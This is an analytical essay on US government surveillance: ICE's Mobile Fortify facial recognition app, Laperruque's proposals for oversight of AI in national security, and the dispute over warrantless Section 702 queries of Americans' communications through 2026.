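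Some police body cameras can now identify passersby in real time. Axon, which makes body cameras for many police departments, tested this feature in a one-month trial with fifty officers in Edmonton, Canada. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, described the trial as preparation for a later release in the United States. Kate Robertson, a researcher at Citizen Lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada, according to the lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

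No American police force is known to have put live facial recognition on its body cameras. Searching the recordings afterward is more common. The Reason Foundation points out that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) policy prohibits identifying people from live body-camera video but allows the agency to analyze stored footage.

### Mobile Fortify

State laws don't bind federal agencies, and no federal statute sets general limits on facial recognition. This gap became much more important in May 2025, when immigration agents began using an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the face with about 200 million images. The app can return the person's name, date of birth, nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered them deported, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

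Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to court filings that Mother Jones describes. An ICE official later told a conference that the figure was above 200,000, according to several attendees cited in 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, keeps the scans for 15 years, even those of citizens. According to an internal document, people can't refuse to be scanned.

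When news of the app broke in June 2025, Laperruque said in a CDT statement that it was "bound to produce errors", as Reason's *How DHS Facial Recognition Tech Spread to ICE Enforcement* reported. That November, Laperruque (2025) wrote in *ICE’s Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger* that police in New York, Miami, Philadelphia and elsewhere say a match can't establish someone's identity, but that ICE reportedly treats matches as definitive. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had indicated that an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app identified its holder as an alien.

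The app's design makes this worse. According to *How ICE Will Spy On Protesters* (Laperruque, 2026), it returns one match with no confidence rating instead of a list of candidates. False matches are a greater risk in a database this large, and an agent who sees only one name can't tell whether another candidate was almost as close.

DHS has not published the app's error rate. Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a citizen whom agents scanned at the Minneapolis airport, told Mother Jones that the app had identified him as someone called "Ali". *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the app misidentified a woman twice during a raid. These cases don't establish how often the app makes mistakes.

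The government says the app is a lawful tool for verifying identity and immigration status accurately. DHS has also pointed to privacy oversight and "strict limits" on the data, according to Castillo's *Eyes Everywhere*. It is hard to give these assurances much weight while the limits are not public. Laperruque noted that the department's last published policy prohibited enforcement actions based only on a match, so ICE was either breaking the policy or had secretly replaced it. Mother Jones reports that DHS took a Biden-era policy on facial recognition off its website in October 2025 and hadn't published a new one by the following March. That makes a secret replacement more plausible, though removing a policy from a website doesn't necessarily repeal it.

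The serious-crime limit would have restricted these scans more than a warrant requirement. Overstaying a visa is a civil violation, and immigration offenses are not on the task force's list, so agents could not have used facial recognition just to check whether someone was in the country lawfully. Under the 2019 recommendations, an officer who has already stopped someone needs probable cause but not a warrant.

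Laperruque's fear about protests also has better evidence now than his Baltimore example, which relied on a vendor's account. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that the department had used facial recognition on protesters, and had identified people at protests in Newark who had also been at protests in Oregon. The administration denies keeping a database of protesters. Even without one, connecting the same people to protests on opposite coasts is very close to what the task force warned about.

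Two lawsuits challenging the scans were pending in March 2026. In one, Illinois and Chicago argue that the app violates state privacy laws and exceeds DHS's legal authority. In the other, the class action *Hussen v. Noem*, the ACLU alleges that agents stop people without suspicion and scan their faces because of their apparent race or ethnicity. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has also filed a complaint to get records about the app.

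DHS has planned a similar app, which would search more than 250 million records, for local police who work with ICE. The planning document gives a launch date of September 2025, but it isn't clear how many officers have the app. NPR reports that about 1,300 agencies take part in the relevant ICE program. Courts may have to decide whether a state's warrant law applies to a local officer who scans someone on ICE's behalf.

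Bills to change federal practice have not advanced so far. Representative Ted Lieu's Facial Recognition Act, which is closest to the task force's approach because it would require court orders, had not advanced since its introduction in July 2025, according to Congress.wiki. Thompson's bill to restrict Mobile Fortify had not advanced by June 2026, according to *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026). Laperruque preferred a bill from Senator Ed Markey that would stop all facial recognition by ICE and Customs and Border Protection, since Thompson's would let them use other systems. He was speaking for himself, not for CDT, and his position goes further than the regulation he usually recommends for police. In September 2026, lawmakers revived a broader proposed moratorium that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress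 to use biometric systems, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026).

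## AI and warrantless searches by security agencies

In his 2024 testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Laperruque pointed out that nobody outside government has a broad list of the AI tools that national security agencies use. Researchers have been able to test facial recognition because the public knows it exists, but they can't test tools they don't know about. Many of his recommendations were ways to check the tools that outsiders can't see.

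He made his case on security grounds, arguing that a system trained on selective data sends investigators after bad leads and that constant false alarms lead officers to ignore the real one. Representative Bennie Thompson made the same point, that "bad technology is bad for security," in his opening statement, which the House Committee on Homeland Security printed.

### Seven principles for government AI

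Laperruque set out seven principles and gave an example or a reason for each:

1. **Proper training data.** Developers trained some facial recognition systems mostly on white men's faces, and those systems misidentified women and people of color far more often.
2. **Independent testing.** Outside experts should test a system before an agency buys it and regularly afterward, with the settings the agency will really use, because a poor design isn't always obvious.
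3. **Use only for the designed purpose.** Software that analyzes social media posts can fail on slang and sarcasm.
4. **Trained staff and human review.** People tend to trust a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. A person should approve any step that affects someone's rights, such as making them a target of surveillance.
5. **Internal governance.** Senior officials should approve risky purchases and uses, and privacy and civil rights staff should take part from the start.
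6. **Protection of rights.** Agencies should not use some tools at all, such as software that scores people on whether they will commit crimes.
7. **Transparency and oversight.** Secrecy makes both harder, but he said it "cannot be an excuse for inaction."

Few officials would object to the first five. DHS had already promised in its 2024 AI Roadmap that its systems would be "rigorously tested." Laperruque welcomed that, but he warned against giving staff broad principles and hoping they would apply these well in each case.

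His own testimony has the same weakness in places. He offered detailed rules only for facial recognition, where he repeated CDT's existing recommendations. For other tools, he wanted Congress to write rules as it learned more about them. That is sensible when so little is public, but it means most of the measures Congress could have enacted immediately were ways to gather information.

He also wanted Congress to look at AI as a threat. An attacker might tamper with software that distributes electricity, for example, or use a faked voice to make a phishing email more convincing. Election offices could face forged records, or more public records requests than staff could answer.

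### An oversight board and published documents

Laperruque's main request was for a bipartisan board inside the executive branch, whose members and staff would have security clearances and access to every use of AI in national security. It would push agencies to follow the rules, get documents declassified and advise Congress and the president. He modeled it on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programs. In 2014 PCLOB reported that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had given no meaningful help against terrorism, and Congress banned the practice the next year.

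PCLOB's evaluation of the program is a good example of what such a board can do, but it came only after Snowden had exposed the program. The board also proved easy to disable. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. An AI board built the same way would be vulnerable to the same problem unless Congress could protect its members from dismissal, and the courts may not allow that.

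Laperruque also asked that agencies review important AI documents for release, including impact assessments, legal analyses and studies of whether a system works. He wanted them to disclose each year the types of AI they use, the data it analyzes, its purposes, how many people it affects and how many court cases include evidence from it. He suggested that Congress make safeguards like these a condition of funding for new AI systems.

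### The federal rules he relied on

Laperruque described a March 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, as an important step. Under the memo, agencies had to stop using AI that posed unacceptable risks to rights or safety if they couldn't reduce those risks. He wanted the memo to be the baseline for a separate memorandum on national security systems, which President Biden signed that October.

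OMB replaced its memo in April 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI that January. The new version still requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight for what it calls "high-impact" AI, so some of the safeguards Laperruque had praised remain. But neither version covers national security systems, and it is unclear how far agencies still follow Biden's separate memorandum. The DHS roadmap was a plan and never bound the department as a statute would. These changes support Laperruque's argument that Congress should write safeguards into law, so that the agencies they restrain can't remove them.

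### How Section 702 reaches Americans

Section 702 surveillance already has statutory rules, court supervision and yearly public statistics, so it is a useful test of the kind of oversight Laperruque wants for AI.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, approves the general scope of collection once a year. Intelligence agencies then choose individual targets without the court's approval, and each target must be a foreigner they believe to be abroad. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview by the community site anoni.net. The agencies give American communications companies a target's email address or phone number, and the companies must hand over the target's messages.

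If a professor in Ohio emails a colleague in Istanbul who is a surveillance target, the government gets her emails too, although it was not looking for her. Officials call this incidental collection. Months later, an FBI agent can search the database for her name or email address and read the results. This search is called a US-person query, and US persons include citizens, permanent residents and American companies. The government would normally have needed a warrant to collect her emails directly, but in this process no judge has considered whether there was any reason to suspect her.

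### The approval he wants before a query

In a brief that names Laperruque as its contact, CDT (2023) says that before any US-person query, officials should show the FISA Court probable cause that the search will return evidence of a crime or that the person is an agent of a foreign power.

That year, the court revealed that in 2022 the FBI had improperly searched for a US senator, a state senator and a judge who had complained to the bureau about a local police chief. Soon afterward, Laperruque said in a CDT statement published by Common Dreams, "One warrantless query for Americans' private communications is one too many." He also said that the government was running hundreds of thousands of queries a year. The FBI now reports 119,383 for 2022, although a count that includes repeated searches for the same person would be higher.

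The legislation CDT supported was less absolute than that quotation. CDT's *Requiring a Warrant for US Person Queries is Critical* (2024) says officials could search for the target of a foreign plot without a warrant if the target consented. A CDT memo (2025) also discusses exemptions for some cybersecurity searches and for metadata, the records of who contacted whom.

According to the memo, officials could get a warrant to search for a victim even without consent. They would need probable cause only to believe that the search would reveal details of the plot, so they wouldn't have to suspect the victim of anything. This avoids the problem with witnesses in the task force's 2019 rule for facial recognition.

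The difficult cases are those where an agent has only a weak tip. Searching for the American's messages may be the quickest way to check the tip, but the agent can't show probable cause before doing the search. The metadata exemption helps, since a suspicious pattern of contacts could justify a warrant to read the messages. It won't always be enough, as Laperruque conceded in 2023 in the case of the former clearance holder.

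### Whether reading the data is a second search

Defenders of warrantless queries say the government has already completed its search by the time an agent types in a name. *Section 702*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that officials don't need a warrant to read information they lawfully hold. It compares a query to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service in a tax fraud case. It adds that the FISA Court has held four times that a query is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

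The comparison isn't very close, because taxpayers send their returns to the government knowing it will read them, while the professor in Ohio sent her emails to a friend. The government could collect them without a warrant only because it was targeting someone else. Tax law also weakens the argument. In criminal cases that aren't about tax, federal investigators generally need a judge's order to get a return from the IRS. Congress can therefore require court approval for data the government already has, even if the Constitution doesn't.

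Other courts have been more sympathetic to Laperruque's position. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a terrorism case from Brooklyn, a federal appeals court suggested in 2019 that a query might need its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. In December 2024, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that a query requires a warrant or a recognized exception. Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries* describes this as the first such ruling by any court. Critics of the FISA Court, writing in Just Security, say all four regular appellate judges who have considered the question rejected the FISA Court's view.

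The ruling has limits. DeArcy Hall thought an exception for foreign intelligence would cover some queries, and she let prosecutors keep their evidence because officials had acted in good faith. As a district judge, she also can't bind the FISA Court. Congress is again Laperruque's surest route to a warrant requirement.

A Lawfare article also raises a practical objection. It compares 69,207 US-person queries with the 352 individual surveillance orders that the FISA Court issued in 2023, and argues that the court's 11 part-time judges couldn't handle so many applications. According to the article, about half of the FBI's queries, or at least the largest share, concerned cyberattacks by foreign states. Consent would remove the need for a judge to review many of those, since hacked companies usually want help.

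The objection has also weakened as the reported number of queries has fallen. The FBI counted 7,413 in 2025. That is still about 21 times the number of orders in 2023, but a court with more judges could probably handle that many, especially if agents stopped running searches they couldn't justify in writing.

Joel (2026), in *A Hybrid Role for the Court in U.S. Person Queries*, looks for a role for the court between requiring a warrant for every query and the present system. Such a role might solve the workload problem, but the 2023 CDT brief called for "a strict and consistent warrant rule."

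### Whether the 2024 reforms worked

Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024 without a warrant requirement, after an amendment to add one failed in the House by a single vote. Instead, the law tightened the FBI's internal approvals and barred queries meant only to find evidence of a crime.

CDT had predicted in *Intelligence Committees’ FISA 702 Bills Permits Continued Abuse of US Person Queries* (2023) that this bar would do almost nothing, because such limits covered circumstances that practically never occur. The FBI ran 57,094 US-person queries in 2023, and the new rule would have kept agents from seeing the results of only four of them, according to the Brennan Center.

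The internal checks look more effective. The FBI's count of US-person queries fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising slightly in 2025. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a 2026 oversight report found that an FBI office now reviews every such query and that the Justice Department audits them weekly. Gerstell (2026) argues in *FISA Section 702 Isn’t Broken* that the reforms are working. If the figures are accurate, they are the best evidence against Laperruque's claim that only a warrant rule can fix the program.

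But the figures may leave out many searches. In 2024 the Justice Department discovered that FBI agents were using an "advanced filter function" to search the data without the required approvals or written reasons, and nobody was counting or auditing those searches. The Brennan Center (2026) says the real totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. The FBI stopped using that tool, but in March 2026 the FISA Court reportedly found a similar one in use. Some of the decline is probably real, since agents now need more approvals, but outsiders can't tell how much.

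### The ruling the government hasn't published

The March ruling could help settle the matter, but it is still secret. According to The American Prospect (2026), the FISA Court issued it on March 17, and the public learned of the judge's objection to the filter tools from a New York Times article in April. The judge nevertheless approved another year of surveillance.

The government must review significant FISA Court opinions for release, and it has committed in its own documents to do so within 180 days. That period ended on September 13. In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. The ruling was still unpublished in early December.

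Laperruque (2026) wrote about the delay in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, published in Just Security on October 29. He accuses the Trump administration of misusing Section 702 and of breaking the law to hide it. The second charge is strong, because the deadline has plainly passed. The first is harder to assess without the ruling. A judge can object to a tool that bypasses the rules without finding that anyone meant to abuse it, and the FBI's first filter tool was in use under Biden.

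The delay also exposes a problem with his plan for AI. In 2024 he told Congress to model the release of AI documents on the release of FISA Court opinions, a reform he had campaigned for ten years earlier. That system has made many opinions public, but it has now delayed one that Congress needed while debating the law. An AI version would need a consequence for missed deadlines, such as suspending the tool, and his testimony doesn't propose one.

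### A law that has lapsed and a program that continues

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Guariglia (2026) reported in *Keep Pushing*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that members of both parties held out for a warrant requirement and that Congress agreed to only ten more days. A further extension ran until June 12, when the law lapsed.

There were other reasons besides the warrant dispute. Trump had tried to tie the renewal to a voting bill that he couldn't get through Congress, according to Masnick and Cushing of the technology blog Techdirt. The law also lost much of its Democratic support because he chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

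The lapse has so far neither ended collection nor stopped agents from searching for Americans without a warrant, so expiry was a weaker threat than Laperruque suggested in 2023. The law allows collection to continue until the court's yearly approval runs out, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on March 17, 2027, and companies must still hand over data.

The real deadline is now next March. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives. The government says more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702. That is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the value comes from searching for Americans.

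Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives in January. They include the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) expects the incoming Democratic majority to be more willing to reform the program, which would explain the hurry. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defense bill and want queries to require a court order. Wyden said in November that he had never felt so close to real reform. The question was still unresolved in early December.

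### Where a judge can help and where a board is needed

Laperruque asks for different outside checks on US-person queries and on AI in national security. He wants a judge to approve each query in advance. For AI, he mostly wants a board with security clearances, published documents and yearly figures, and he reserves warrants for particular tools such as facial recognition. The difference makes sense because a judge can decide whether there is good reason to search for one named person. When software sorts millions of travelers or messages, there is no single suspect for a judge to consider, so somebody has to examine the whole system.

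Secrecy weakens both checks. In an ordinary criminal case, a defendant can challenge a warrant after the search. Most people whose messages the FBI reads under Section 702 never face charges and never find out, so they can't challenge the search. The FISA Court usually hears only from the government and has to rely on officials to report their own mistakes. A board has better access, but it can't tell the public about a classified problem unless the agencies agree to release the information.

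The filter tools also show how software can get around a warrant requirement. They apparently let analysts narrow a foreign target's messages to those with a particular American without recording a query for that person. Language models could make this much easier. An analyst might ask one to summarize everything a target in Istanbul discussed that month, and the answer could describe the Ohio professor's emails even though nobody typed her name. Congress would have to define a query by whose messages the software reads or reveals, as well as by what the analyst types, to cover that case.
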